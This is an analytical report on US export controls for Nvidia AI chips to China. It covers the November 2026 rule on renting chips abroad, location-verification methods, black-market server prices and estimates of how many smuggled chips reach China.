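Until November 2026, renting was the best route by all of these measures. A Chinese company that rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia got large clusters with the manufacturer's support and appeared to break no law. The October 2023 rule applied to chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that it did not expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold their computing power to Chinese customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips.

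ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of all Chinese AI computing in November 2026. Their share of computing for training the most advanced models was higher, at about a third, or some 1.2 million H100 equivalents, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than domestic ones. ChinaTalk describes these numbers as illustrative. In April, before it rebuilt its model, it had put the rented share of the total at more than a third. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that Chinese developers trained six of their leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they can only rent or smuggle.

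This route had limited capacity at any given time, but it was growing fast. By ChinaTalk's count, sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. The capacity is also concentrated in a few sites, with three data centres in Johor holding roughly 94 percent of the overseas computing that the research group Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide or move, whereas a smuggling network can split into a dozen smaller ones, so this large route was unusually easy to police.

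### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau released an interim final rule that took effect three days later, before the public had commented on it. According to National Law Review, anyone who exports advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or in other countries on the American arms-embargo list. The same applies to anyone who later moves the chips on.

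Twelve million TPP is the capacity of about 758 H100s or 223 B300s. At 40 percent of their peak, the H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations of a very large training run. A Chinese company can still rent a cluster of that size without anyone applying for a licence, and use it to run experiments, train small models or serve a modest number of users. The threshold therefore limits the scale of renting but does not prevent it.

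Companies could try to get around a threshold by staying just below it at many sites. The Bureau anticipated this by adding up the computing at "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites connected, physically or digitally, to operate as one pool. To keep 1.2 million H100-equivalents below the limit, Chinese companies would have to split them among nearly 1,600 unconnected data centres, and they could not combine those chips for one training run. Splitting is more practical for work that needs few chips at a time, such as answering users' requests. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that a customer refused by one provider can spread its computing over several providers or jurisdictions.

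Chinese companies could also use other firms to hide their involvement. The seller of the chips therefore has to find out who the data centre's customers are, including whether anyone in China or another listed country owns or controls them indirectly. If the data centre won't answer, the Bureau presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), computing for a customer elsewhere also counts if that customer trains or supplies models for a Chinese company. A data centre that starts with permitted customers needs authorisation to take on a large Chinese tenant later.

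The same rule narrows two other routes. To limit diversion, it requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. Tightening several routes together makes sense because, as the example shows, closing one does less when the next cheapest has spare capacity. If the rule works, the price of smuggled servers should rise as former renters bid for them.

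How much the rule will achieve is uncertain, partly because the Bureau will review licence applications case by case and has listed no factors that would decide them. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes case-by-case review to mean that the Bureau is open to granting licences. Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) counts those days from 19 November, so the deadline is 17 February 2027. Data centres that miss it may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that the rule does not specify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. For chips already installed, the practical pressure may therefore be the threat of losing access to later generations. That threat would worry an operator planning to expand much more than it would worry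 one content with its current hardware.

Computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks videos or products for users, needs no licence. This could be a large exception. DayOne, which runs the two biggest sites in Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a technology company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. The definition excludes systems that generate new content, but to enforce that limit an inspector would have to establish what tens of thousands of chips were doing.

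Data centres inside the United States are a bigger gap. Chips installed in Virginia have never been exported, so the rule's text doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents them there. ChinaTalk expects officials to deal with this. If they don't, the weakest-link criticism will apply in full, because American data centres have ample capacity. ChinaTalk expects them to reach 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026, while the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted before the rule that the largest Chinese cloud companies would be leasing nearly 4 gigawatts overseas by 2029. However, American operators would be easier to watch than Malaysian ones, and officials can apply pressure without a rule. After they expressed concern, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to China's Tencent in early November.

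The rule's legal basis is also doubtful. The House of Representatives had passed a Remote Access Security Act, with the Bureau's support, to give the Bureau explicit power over rented computing, but the bill stalled in the Senate. WilmerHale reads the Bureau's support as a sign that it thought it needed new powers, and doubts that existing law covers everything in the rule. The Bureau now also says that the 2023 rule always applied where Chinese companies used more than half of a data centre's computing. Morrison Foerster calls its claims about past rentals "contestable", but they may still have had an effect. Nvidia has begun requiring partners to reserve 51 percent of their services for customers who aren't Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, which would keep Chinese customers' share just under half.

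The government used the language of both standards to describe the rule's purpose. In the press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was designed to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented" through remote computing, which sounds like leak-proof denial. The text of the rule, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), has the more modest aim of undermining the ability of Chinese and other listed companies to train advanced models on American chips. Because the rule has a threshold, an exception and case-by-case licences, it can achieve only the more modest aim.

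ChinaTalk has tried to measure the effect in months. It defines the delay as how much later Chinese companies have access to a given amount of computing than they would have without the rule. If they reach a level in June that they would otherwise have reached in March, the delay is three months. The model counts installed chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including those rented abroad. For every 10 percentage points of rented computing that the rule actually stops, the delay by the end of 2028 is a little over a month. If the delay is proportional to the share stopped, stopping 20 percent would cause a delay of a little over two months, and the six-month delay in the article's title would require stopping somewhat more than half.

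The largest unknown in the model is how much of the renting the rule will stop, which accounts for about half of the spread in its results. The results are also in months of computing, and ChinaTalk expects the gap between Chinese and American AI models to be narrower than the gap in computing, because the side that is behind can imitate, distil or steal.

### Checking where the chips are

Location checks address smuggling. An exporter currently has little way of knowing whether a chip sold to a company in Malaysia is still there a month later. Avellar and Grunewald examine several methods of checking that could be in use within about a year. They argue that a check is useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion is still possible.

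The cheapest continuous method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a chip in Johor can answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, while the round trip from Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, takes at least 26 milliseconds. The reply has to carry a digital signature that only that chip can produce. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave another machine in Johor to answer for it. A poor connection can also delay a reply, so a late one doesn't prove that the chip has moved, but it gives officials a reason to look. Officials learn little from this method while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

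Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and not invasive. They rate checks of shipping documents as having low effectiveness, because smugglers can forge them, and video inspections as medium, because the operator can stage them. In-person visits are highly effective but expensive and intrusive, and even these can fail. The indictment in the Super Micro case alleges that the conspirators set up non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, after the real ones had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Another proposal is to ask owners at short notice to send back specific chips chosen at random, which an owner who had only replicas could not do.

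The methods work best together. The timing checks could run continuously, with inspectors visiting only where something looks wrong, which matters for an agency with a small budget and outdated technology. Each method adds to the time, money or risk involved in smuggling. A smuggler now has to tamper with a chip's signature, explain why thousands of chips have stopped responding, or build convincing replicas and hire people to stand beside them. Ansari argues that enforcement hardware needs to be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, so that interference leaves traces even if it succeeds. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a similar principle, compromise recording, in 1975.

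Sanders told The Cipher Brief that location checks could reduce smuggling to negligible levels if there were the political will. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that a proposed mandate for the checks was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could of course do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

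Nvidia has since done part of this voluntarily. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that Nvidia will require some foreign cloud companies specialising in AI to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as Oracle was reportedly going to lease to Tencent alone. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, but it has not disclosed any penalties for noncompliance, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out.

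Even a perfect location check would not limit renting, because a chip in Johor that a Chinese tenant uses remotely is where it should be. In the example, each smuggled chip that the checks stop adds 1.5 to the rival's costs if renting is limited, and nothing if renting is unlimited. The value of location checks therefore depends heavily on how strictly officials enforce the November rule.

### How much cost is enough

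Saltzer and Schroeder advised comparing the cost of circumvention with the attacker's resources, and China's are very large. A B300 bought as part of a server in the United States costs roughly $70,000, so the extra 114,000 chips in the example would cost about $8 billion. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that the Chinese government has put well over $150 billion into semiconductors for 2014 to 2030, or around $9 billion a year. The added expense would hurt, but a government that considered frontier AI vital could find the money. A control that only raises prices will discourage companies with thin margins long before it discourages the state behind them.

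Supporters of cost imposition also have to explain which leaks they would count as failures. FDD's claim that a black market proves the controls are working is partly right. Buyers wouldn't pay smugglers a premium if they could order from the manufacturer, so the market shows that the controls have interrupted ordinary supply. But a black market could also supply every chip China wants at a premium of 5 percent, and controls that achieved so little would hardly be worth the trouble. If both the absence and the abundance of smuggling are taken as proof that the controls work, no amount of smuggling could count against them.

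Heim is more willing to call a leak a failure. He applies the phrase "massive failure" to a case in which TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. (The Cipher Brief cites congressional testimony that puts the number at about 2 million.) By Heim's count, the dies gave China computing power equivalent to about 1 million H100s, nearly as much as ChinaTalk estimates Chinese developers were renting for frontier work in November 2026. They came from the factory that the controls were meant to put out of Huawei's reach. People who judge controls by the costs they impose can still call this a failure.

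It is harder to say what would count as failure for the controls as a whole. Delay is measured against a world without controls, which nobody can observe, so a defender can always say that China would otherwise have been further ahead. Heim's position is consistent because he predicted parity between the best models, but that prediction also rules out the most visible evidence of failure. Parity would count against Raimondo's goal of keeping China from training frontier models.

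Defenders of the controls could, however, say in advance which measurable results would count as failure. Heim put American computing capacity at roughly ten times China's in 2025. If that ratio shrank steadily under strict enforcement, the controls would be failing by his own measure. They would also be failing if any route, legal or not, could supply most of what Chinese developers need at close to the list price. The November rule offers an early test. If officials license most of the large tenants in Johor, or if those tenants move to Virginia, the rule will have caused very little delay despite the added paperwork.

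## What buyers in China pay for smuggled chips, and what the price shows

In late 2025, a smuggled server with eight Nvidia B300 chips cost about 4 million yuan in China, perhaps 15 percent more than in the United States. A year later, traders were asking about 22 million yuan, or some $3 million. If controls work by making chips expensive for Chinese developers, they seem to have worked much better in 2026 than in 2025. But growing Chinese demand and Beijing's blocks on some legal imports may also have raised the price in 2026, and buyers don't always pay what traders ask.

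### The reported prices

Most of what outsiders know about this market comes from a few journalists who asked Chinese traders for prices, and from outlets that repeated their findings. The reported prices begin in spring 2025, just after Washington stopped sales of the H20. A server with eight B200s, the chip that preceded the B300, cost more than 4 million yuan in mid-May, when large numbers first reached China, according to a Financial Times article reposted as *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. By July the price had fallen to 3–3.5 million yuan, about 50 percent above the American price. More servers had arrived by then, but demand had also weakened. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* reports that the market went quiet once Nvidia announced that Washington would soon license the H20 again. Some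 buyers apparently preferred a weaker legal chip to a stronger smuggled one.

In January 2026 the South China Morning Post found a premium of the same size on H200 servers, though relative to the official list price in mainland China, according to Finviz's *Nvidia Chips Fetch Record Premiums On China's Black Market*. In June the Financial Times reported that even servers with the A100, which dates from 2020, had tripled in price, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. A commentary on the website Freedom Bunker gives the latest figure, from early December, citing three resellers who spoke to the South China Morning Post.

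| Date | Chips in the server | Price in China | American price or premium in the same report | Original outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | B200 | over 4 million yuan | none given | Financial Times |
| July 2025 | B200 | 3 to 3.5 million yuan | premium of about 50% | Financial Times, in Tom's Hardware |
| Late 2025 | B300 | about 4 million yuan | about $500,000 | Reuters, in The Standard |
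| Late 2025 | A100 | about 200,000 yuan | none given | Financial Times, in Tom's Hardware |
| January 2026 | H200 | about 2.3 million yuan | premium of about 50% | South China Morning Post, in Finviz |
| April 2026 | B300 | about 7 million yuan | about $550,000 | Reuters, in The Standard |
| June 2026 | B300 | over 8 million yuan | nearly $400,000 | Financial Times, in Tom's Hardware |
| June 2026 | A100 | up to 600,000 yuan | none given | Financial Times, in Tom's Hardware |
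| September 2026 | B300 | $2 million, as a trader recalled in November | none given | Washington Post, in The Insider |
| November 2026 | B300 | $3 to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | Washington Post, in Tom's Hardware |
| December 2026 | B300 | about 22 million yuan | $770,000 to $1.2 million | South China Morning Post, in Freedom Bunker |

The yuan prices are more reliable than the dollar prices because the reports use different exchange rates. Freedom Bunker converts the server's price of 22 million yuan to $3 million, a rate of 7.3 yuan to the dollar. The Insider's conversion for the same market implies a rate of about 6.7, which would put the server at nearly $3.3 million.

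### Which American price?

The premium also depends on the American price, and reported figures for it differ by up to a factor of three. A $3 million server costs 7.5 times the Financial Times's figure of $400,000. It costs five to six times the $500,000 to $600,000 that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave the Washington Post, and 2.5 to 3.9 times the prices in the third-party listings that the South China Morning Post used.

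Some of this disagreement may reflect differences between the machines. Listed prices vary by server maker, and resellers add a margin. American prices were also rising, by about 10 percent between late 2025 and April 2026 according to Reuters. A memory shortage was making components more expensive everywhere. If the American price did double between June and December, the premium grew much more slowly than the price in Shenzhen.

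The size of the premium in late 2025 depends heavily on which American price is used. Four million yuan was then about $570,000, which is 14 percent more than Reuters's American price and 43 percent more than the Financial Times's. A 14 percent premium would mean that the controls added little to a developer's costs, while 43 percent would be in line with the premiums on the B200 and H200. If the American price is held at $550,000, the price in China was 1.8 times the American price in April, about 2.1 times in June, 3.6 times in September and 5.5 times by December. The premium rises under any reasonable choice of American price, but its size at a given date depends on that choice.

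A developer who wanted 10,000 B300s would need 1,250 servers. They would cost $3.75 billion in China at $3 million each, compared with about $0.69 billion in the United States at $550,000 each. The difference of $3.06 billion is about a third of what the Chinese government puts into semiconductors in an average year, based on an industry estimate that The Cipher Brief cites. At the highest American price, $1.2 million, the difference is $2.25 billion.

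Probably no one could place such an order. Traders quote for one server at a time, and a buyer looking for 1,250 would push up the price or exhaust the supply. But bulk deals did happen in 2025, when one distributor, Gate of the Era, sold several hundred racks of B200s for nearly $400 million.

### What sellers charge for risk

Economists often explain the price of illegal goods by what sellers must earn to make the risk worthwhile. Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman set out this theory for drugs in *Risks and Prices* (1986). A dealer risks prison, police seizure of his stock and violence from other dealers, and he will stay in business only if the price compensates him. Enforcement therefore works much like a tax that dealers pass on to their customers.

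Reuter and Kleiman used the theory to explain why a large federal campaign against cocaine and marijuana had done little to make either drug scarcer. Federal agents concentrated on importers and high-level distributors, who receive a modest share of the street price. If a tenth of the street price goes to importers, doubling their costs raises that price by only a tenth.

Pressure on chip smugglers should have more effect than pressure on drug traffickers. Servers aren't split up and resold in small amounts as drugs are, so nearly the whole markup goes to the people who divert them, move them and broker the sale. The Insider notes that Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips once they have arrived, so the legal risk falls mainly on those who buy servers abroad and ship them. Transport costs little compared with the value of the goods. A packed rack of eight B200s is about the size of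 a large suitcase and weighs close to 150 kilograms.

A formula gives an idea of how much risk can add. Let c be the open-market price of a server, h the cost of moving it, r what the smuggler wants per server for risking prison, and q the share of servers that officials seize. A smuggler who bears the losses himself breaks even at the price

P = (c + h + r) / (1 − q)

Suppose that c is $550,000, h is $50,000 and r is $40,000, and that officials seize one server in five. P is then $800,000, or 45 percent above the open-market price, which is close to the premiums that newspapers reported in 2025. For P to reach $3 million at the same seizure rate, r would have to be $1.8 million, so a crew that moved 100 servers a year would be asking $180 million for the risk of prison. If r stayed at $40,000, officials would have to seize nearly four servers in five. These numbers are invented, but it is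 hard to think of realistic ones that would bring P to $3 million.

Brokers' margins could explain part of the rest. If a server passes through five brokers who each add 10 percent, $800,000 becomes about $1.3 million. Scarcity probably explains most of what remains. Smugglers cannot quickly bring in more servers, so the price rises until enough buyers drop out.

High profits have drawn new people into the smuggling trade, but competition will lower the price only if some of them find a new way of getting servers out of the legal market. UDN's *美打擊晶片走私導致價格飆漲 輝達設備在中國喊價300萬美元*, a Taiwanese article, cites the Chinese business magazine Caijing on gold dealers, former bitcoin miners and even beauty-salon owners who have taken up the trade. One broker flew from Nanjing to Shenzhen to follow up a lead on some B300s and found 40 or 50 people waiting in the lobby of a building, all of them middlemen.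 Such newcomers spread rumours and add their own margins to the price, but they don't increase the supply of servers. The reward for finding a new source is now very large. Freedom Bunker calculates that the gap between the Chinese and American prices is about $225,000 to $280,000 a chip.

### Short supply and eager buyers

Delivery times are better evidence of scarcity than prices, because a trader who charges more only for his risk could still deliver promptly. Two of the resellers in the December report said buyers had to wait several weeks or longer. Another, in Shenzhen, said that B300 servers had "long been out of stock" through his channels, both to buy and to rent, and that the best he could offer was an H200, H100 or A100. The premium does not account for these delays or the lack of repairs. Nvidia told the Financial Times that building data centres from smuggled chips was a "dead-end".

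Demand for servers was also rising because people were using Chinese AI models more. Morgan Stanley reported that use of models from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu and of Alibaba's Qwen rose as much as six- or sevenfold between December 2025 and February and March 2026, measured in tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Companies with usage growing that fast will pay more for servers regardless of US policy.

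The A100's price tripled, which shows the effect of this demand. The chip is so old that most of those on sale in China were probably already there, so their owners didn't need to be compensated for smuggling them in 2026. Buyers who couldn't get or afford better chips must have bid for old ones, and some turned to gaming and workstation cards. The price of Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000. Rising memory prices also contributed, since they made new hardware of any brand more expensive.

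Semafor is partly right to treat the soaring demand for the B300 as a sign of the harm American restrictions have done to Chinese technology companies. The restrictions do prevent those companies from ordering the chip from Nvidia, but American companies were also competing for B300s, and a boom in demand would have made servers expensive in China even without controls. The controls can account for, at most, the difference between the Chinese and American prices.

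### Beijing's own import curbs

The Chinese government has kept out some of the chips that Washington was willing to sell. In 2025 it urged companies to avoid the H20 (Thubron). In January 2026, weeks after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, it reportedly told technology companies to hold off on orders (Nusca 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*). Customs officers then held the chips at the border. Buyers had to choose between paying more for smuggled H200s and settling for weaker Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*.

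According to the Washington think tank IFP, Nvidia was reportedly offering the H200 legally in China at $27,000, less than the $30,000 to $34,000 that online sellers asked in the United States. Eight would have cost $216,000. A smuggled server with eight H200s cost about $330,000, though that price includes the rest of the machine. If Beijing had let the legal chips in, few buyers would have had a reason to pay the smugglers' premium on this model, so it is wrong to count all of it as a cost that Washington imposed.

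It is less clear how much Beijing's curbs raised the price of the B300, which Washington would not have licensed anyway. Reuters's sources said that uncertainty over the H200 had helped push up B300 prices, which makes sense because a company that can't get one chip will bid for the other. But Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Huawei's chips, and each company that complies reduces demand for Nvidia's. The Financial Times attributed the shortage of legal H200s to orders given to Chinese customs, but Beijing was not solely responsible, because in April the two governments were still arguing about the terms of sale. According to Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, Nvidia had sent some chips under tightly controlled conditions by September. B300 prices still kept rising.

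### The crackdown of 2026

The United States stepped up enforcement at the end of 2025, which makes 2026 a rough natural experiment in how enforcement affects prices. On 19 March, American prosecutors unsealed charges against a co-founder of Super Micro. Taiwan and Malaysia opened their own investigations. Between late 2025 and the end of April, the price of a B300 server in China rose by 75 percent, from 4 million yuan to 7 million.

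The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) traces the surge directly to the Super Micro arrest, which it says showed brokers and shippers that the danger had increased. Reuters's four sources also blamed the prosecution for the scarcity, but said prices had been climbing since early in the year, before anyone was arrested. Over the same months the American price rose by only about 10 percent, so worldwide demand and memory costs can't explain much of the jump. That leaves three causes that operated in China at the same time: the crackdown, the growing use of Chinese models, and the H200s stuck at customs. With one price series and no similar market that escaped the crackdown, nobody can say how much each contributed.

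The later increases are harder to attribute to enforcement. The price rose by only a seventh between April and June, then by roughly 70 percent by September, from a little over 8 million yuan to about $2 million. The second increase came well before the November rule on rented computing, and no prosecution on the scale of the Super Micro case accompanied it. A raid on Nvidia's Taipei office in July may have frightened some suppliers, but it is unlikely to have caused such a large increase by itself. Stocks smuggled in during 2025 may have run down only gradually, delaying the full effect of the spring crackdown by months. A continuing boom in demand would have produced the same pattern of prices.

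Prices in China jumped again in the autumn, by almost 50 percent according to the December report. Prices outside China fell, which provides a better comparison than was available for the earlier jump. After the November rule, data centres in Asia lost Chinese tenants and tried to replace them. *Thousands of Nvidia B300s reportedly go up for sale* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres with Chinese customers. The president of GPU Mart, an online hardware marketplace, said the new rule was the direct cause of these sales. In the United States, the hourly rent of a B300 fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19, and some multi-year rents in Asia reportedly dropped by 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks.

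Rents rose in Shenzhen but appeared to fall outside China, which suggests that a worldwide boom did not cause the rise. The pattern is what we would expect if chips had become harder to get into China, making them scarcer there and more plentiful elsewhere. It is the best evidence so far that tighter controls raise the price of smuggled servers, and it fits the expectation that former renters would start bidding for them. The fall outside China may be smaller than it looks, though. Freedom Bunker notes that the standard rental indices had not dropped, and that an expert consulted by JPMorgan saw no sign of new chips undercutting older ones.

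Other events in November also make the comparison harder to interpret. Nvidia asked manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on 12 November and returned on the 23rd, and traders in Shenzhen blamed high prices partly on uncertainty about the company's leadership, according to Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*. Speculation may also have raised prices. One trader told the New York Post that supplies would run out within two or three months and that the price of a server might reach $4.5 million. A dealer who believes this has good reason to hold back stock, which raises the current price even if as many servers arrive as before.

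### Renting inside China

In 2024, two years after the first chip rule, Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight controlled A100 chips, 40 percent less than the roughly $10 charged by American ones, according to a Financial Times report summarised in GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. These prices suggest that the chips were not scarce in China and that controls had not yet made computing expensive there.

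The comparison has limits. Nvidia could sell A100s to Chinese companies without a licence until late August 2022, so much of the stock in 2024 may never have been smuggled. Rents also depend on electricity, wages and competition among data centres. The A100 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, and its low price is weak evidence of how easily a developer could get thousands of H100s in one place. Even so, the Financial Times attributed the discount to an abundance of smuggled chips, and its survey found that Chinese rents had matched or passed American ones by mid-2026. This supports the view that the controls became much more effective in 2026, although growing demand would also have pushed rents up.

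Rents reflect the value of computing itself, whereas the price of a server also depends on what its buyer expects in the future. In April a B300 server rented for as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. At that rate a server bought for 7 million yuan would take 37 months to pay for itself, before electricity and repairs. In the United States a $550,000 server rented out around the clock at October's hourly rate would take about a year. Hourly rents are higher than those on long contracts, so this comparison exaggerates the gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Chinese buyers were paying for more than the income a server would bring at those rents. They may have expected rents to rise, or wanted machines that no rental company could take away. Some of the quoted prices may also have been higher than what buyers paid.

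Rents inside China have risen since then, but apparently by less than server prices. One reseller said B300 rents rose nearly 10 percent between mid-November and early December. Many companies prefer to rent anyway, because they fear American sanctions if they own Nvidia hardware.

Freedom Bunker calculates that $3 million would rent eight B300s for about six years at American hourly rates, probably longer than the chips will be useful. It concludes that nobody would buy at that price unless the alternative was to have no computing at all. This conclusion is too strong, because the November rule leaves small foreign clusters open to Chinese customers, so a company that needs only eight B300s may still be able to rent them abroad. Buyers who pay $3 million must have some reason to want the hardware in China, such as data they can't or won't send abroad, or a lack of trust that foreign providers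 will keep serving them. The price they pay is therefore a poor guide to what computing costs the average Chinese developer.

### Can the quotes be trusted?

Three resellers supplied the December price, and Reuters relied on four sources in April. People who sell smuggled servers benefit when others believe that prices are high and will soon rise further. Hindustan Times reports that the New York Post could not verify the listings it found on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and that people who know the trade warned that many of the sellers might be middlemen or scammers. A source in Shenzhen said that anyone who claims on the messaging service WeChat to have servers in stock is only a middleman.

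The Washington Post's correspondents saw gaming and workstation cards at the market in Shenzhen but could not confirm that the B300 servers were available. Sellers wanted a deposit before showing any. If ten middlemen advertise the same machine, it can be counted as ten. CNAS (2025) had this problem when it counted 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and described its data as "patchy and likely unreliable".

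A bank loan offers a rare check on the traders' claims. According to Freedom Bunker, Bloomberg used a public warranty database to trace a rack of 72 Blackwell chips to a data centre in Shanghai, and found that its owner had pledged it as security for a $14 million loan. That is about $194,000 a chip, or nearly $1.6 million for eight. Banks usually lend less than the security is worth, so this lender probably valued the chips at more than that. The rack also contains other processors and a lot of networking equipment, so the comparison with a B300 server is inexact. Still, the loan makes it more plausible that Blackwell chips sell for far more in China than in the United States.

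Completed sales would be better evidence than loans or listings. Tom's Hardware reports that procurement records of Chinese public institutions show orders for restricted chips. Collecting the prices in those records would produce a series that does not depend on what traders tell journalists.

### Few chips or rich buyers

Even a reliable price would not show how many servers get through, and if the controls stopped smuggling altogether, there would be no price to report. Suppose that smugglers brought 10,000 servers into China in one year and that the price then rose to $3 million. If the price rose because only 2,000 got through the next year, Chinese developers got 8,000 fewer servers. If all 10,000 still arrived and buyers had much more to spend, the developers lost no computing but paid $24.5 billion more than the servers would have cost in America. Most supporters of the controls would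 consider the loss of the servers a greater success.

Even rich buyers will pay only so much. Wu, the trader who quoted a price for the Washington Post, said that tighter supply raises prices, but that past a certain point demand becomes very low, which hurts his business. If he is right, the price will eventually stop rising while sales keep falling, and anyone watching only the price might conclude that the controls no longer had any effect.

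Researchers can separate prices from quantities more easily for Russia, which has bought sanctioned goods through third countries since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, because the exporting countries record both. Korhonen and Simola (2025) used these records in *From sanctions to price surges*, a paper from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. They found that the prices of sanctioned goods had risen, often drastically, even when the seller's country had not joined the sanctions. They take this as strong evidence that the sanctions limited Russia's access to the goods.

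The same institute found that Chinese goods subject to export controls became 87 percent more expensive for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). Prices of similar goods rose 9 percent for buyers in other countries, who serve as a comparison group that the chip market mostly lacks. By 2024 Russian buyers were paying about 70 percent more than if their prices had risen at the same rate as everyone else's. That is a little above the premium on a B200 server in mid-2025 and far below the one on a B300 at the end of 2026. Russia could buy most of the goods it wanted from several makers, but only Nvidia sells the B300.

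A high price may reveal little about how far supply has fallen. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports that Russian imports of ball bearings from China were 76 percent higher by value in 2024 than in 2021 but 13 percent lower by volume, which means the price per unit had doubled. If smuggled servers followed this pattern, a high premium would mean that Chinese developers were spending much more money but losing only a little computing power.

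Other Russian imports fell much further. KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, found in its *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026) that the volume of critical components reaching Russia dropped sharply after the controls began. In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) calculated that countries outside the sanctions had fully made up the loss for two-thirds of strategic products. They also found that Russia's import prices rose by 15.7 percent between the first and second quarters of 2022, even though its new suppliers were cheaper. A buyer that pays more may therefore replace most of what it has lost or go without, depending on how many others can make the product.

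Because chip smuggling leaves no comparable customs record, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on indictments and press investigations. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. At that point, the premium on a server was still 50 percent or less.

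## How many chips get through, and whether the shortage slows Chinese developers

Epoch AI is 90 percent confident that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, or roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained some 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production. Smuggled chips would then make up 35 percent of China's total at the median estimate of smuggling, 19 percent at the low end and 57 percent at the high end. These figures cover only chips physically in China, not those that Chinese companies rented abroad.

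### Estimating a trade that nobody records

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal market outside China and reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore estimates the total twice, once from evidence about diversion and once from evidence about resale, and expects the answers to roughly agree. For each estimate, it runs thousands of simulations, each with a randomly drawn value for every uncertain quantity.

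Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts with twelve alleged cases from indictments and press investigations. The smallest involves a college student with six chips, and the largest, the Super Micro case, involves about 80,000. The twelve cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that officials and journalists have found.

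Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling the authorities detect. Epoch AI uses a median estimate of 25 percent, partly because studies of other offences suggest that the authorities detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. It assumes a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can also uncover his earlier shipments. Its range is 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note.

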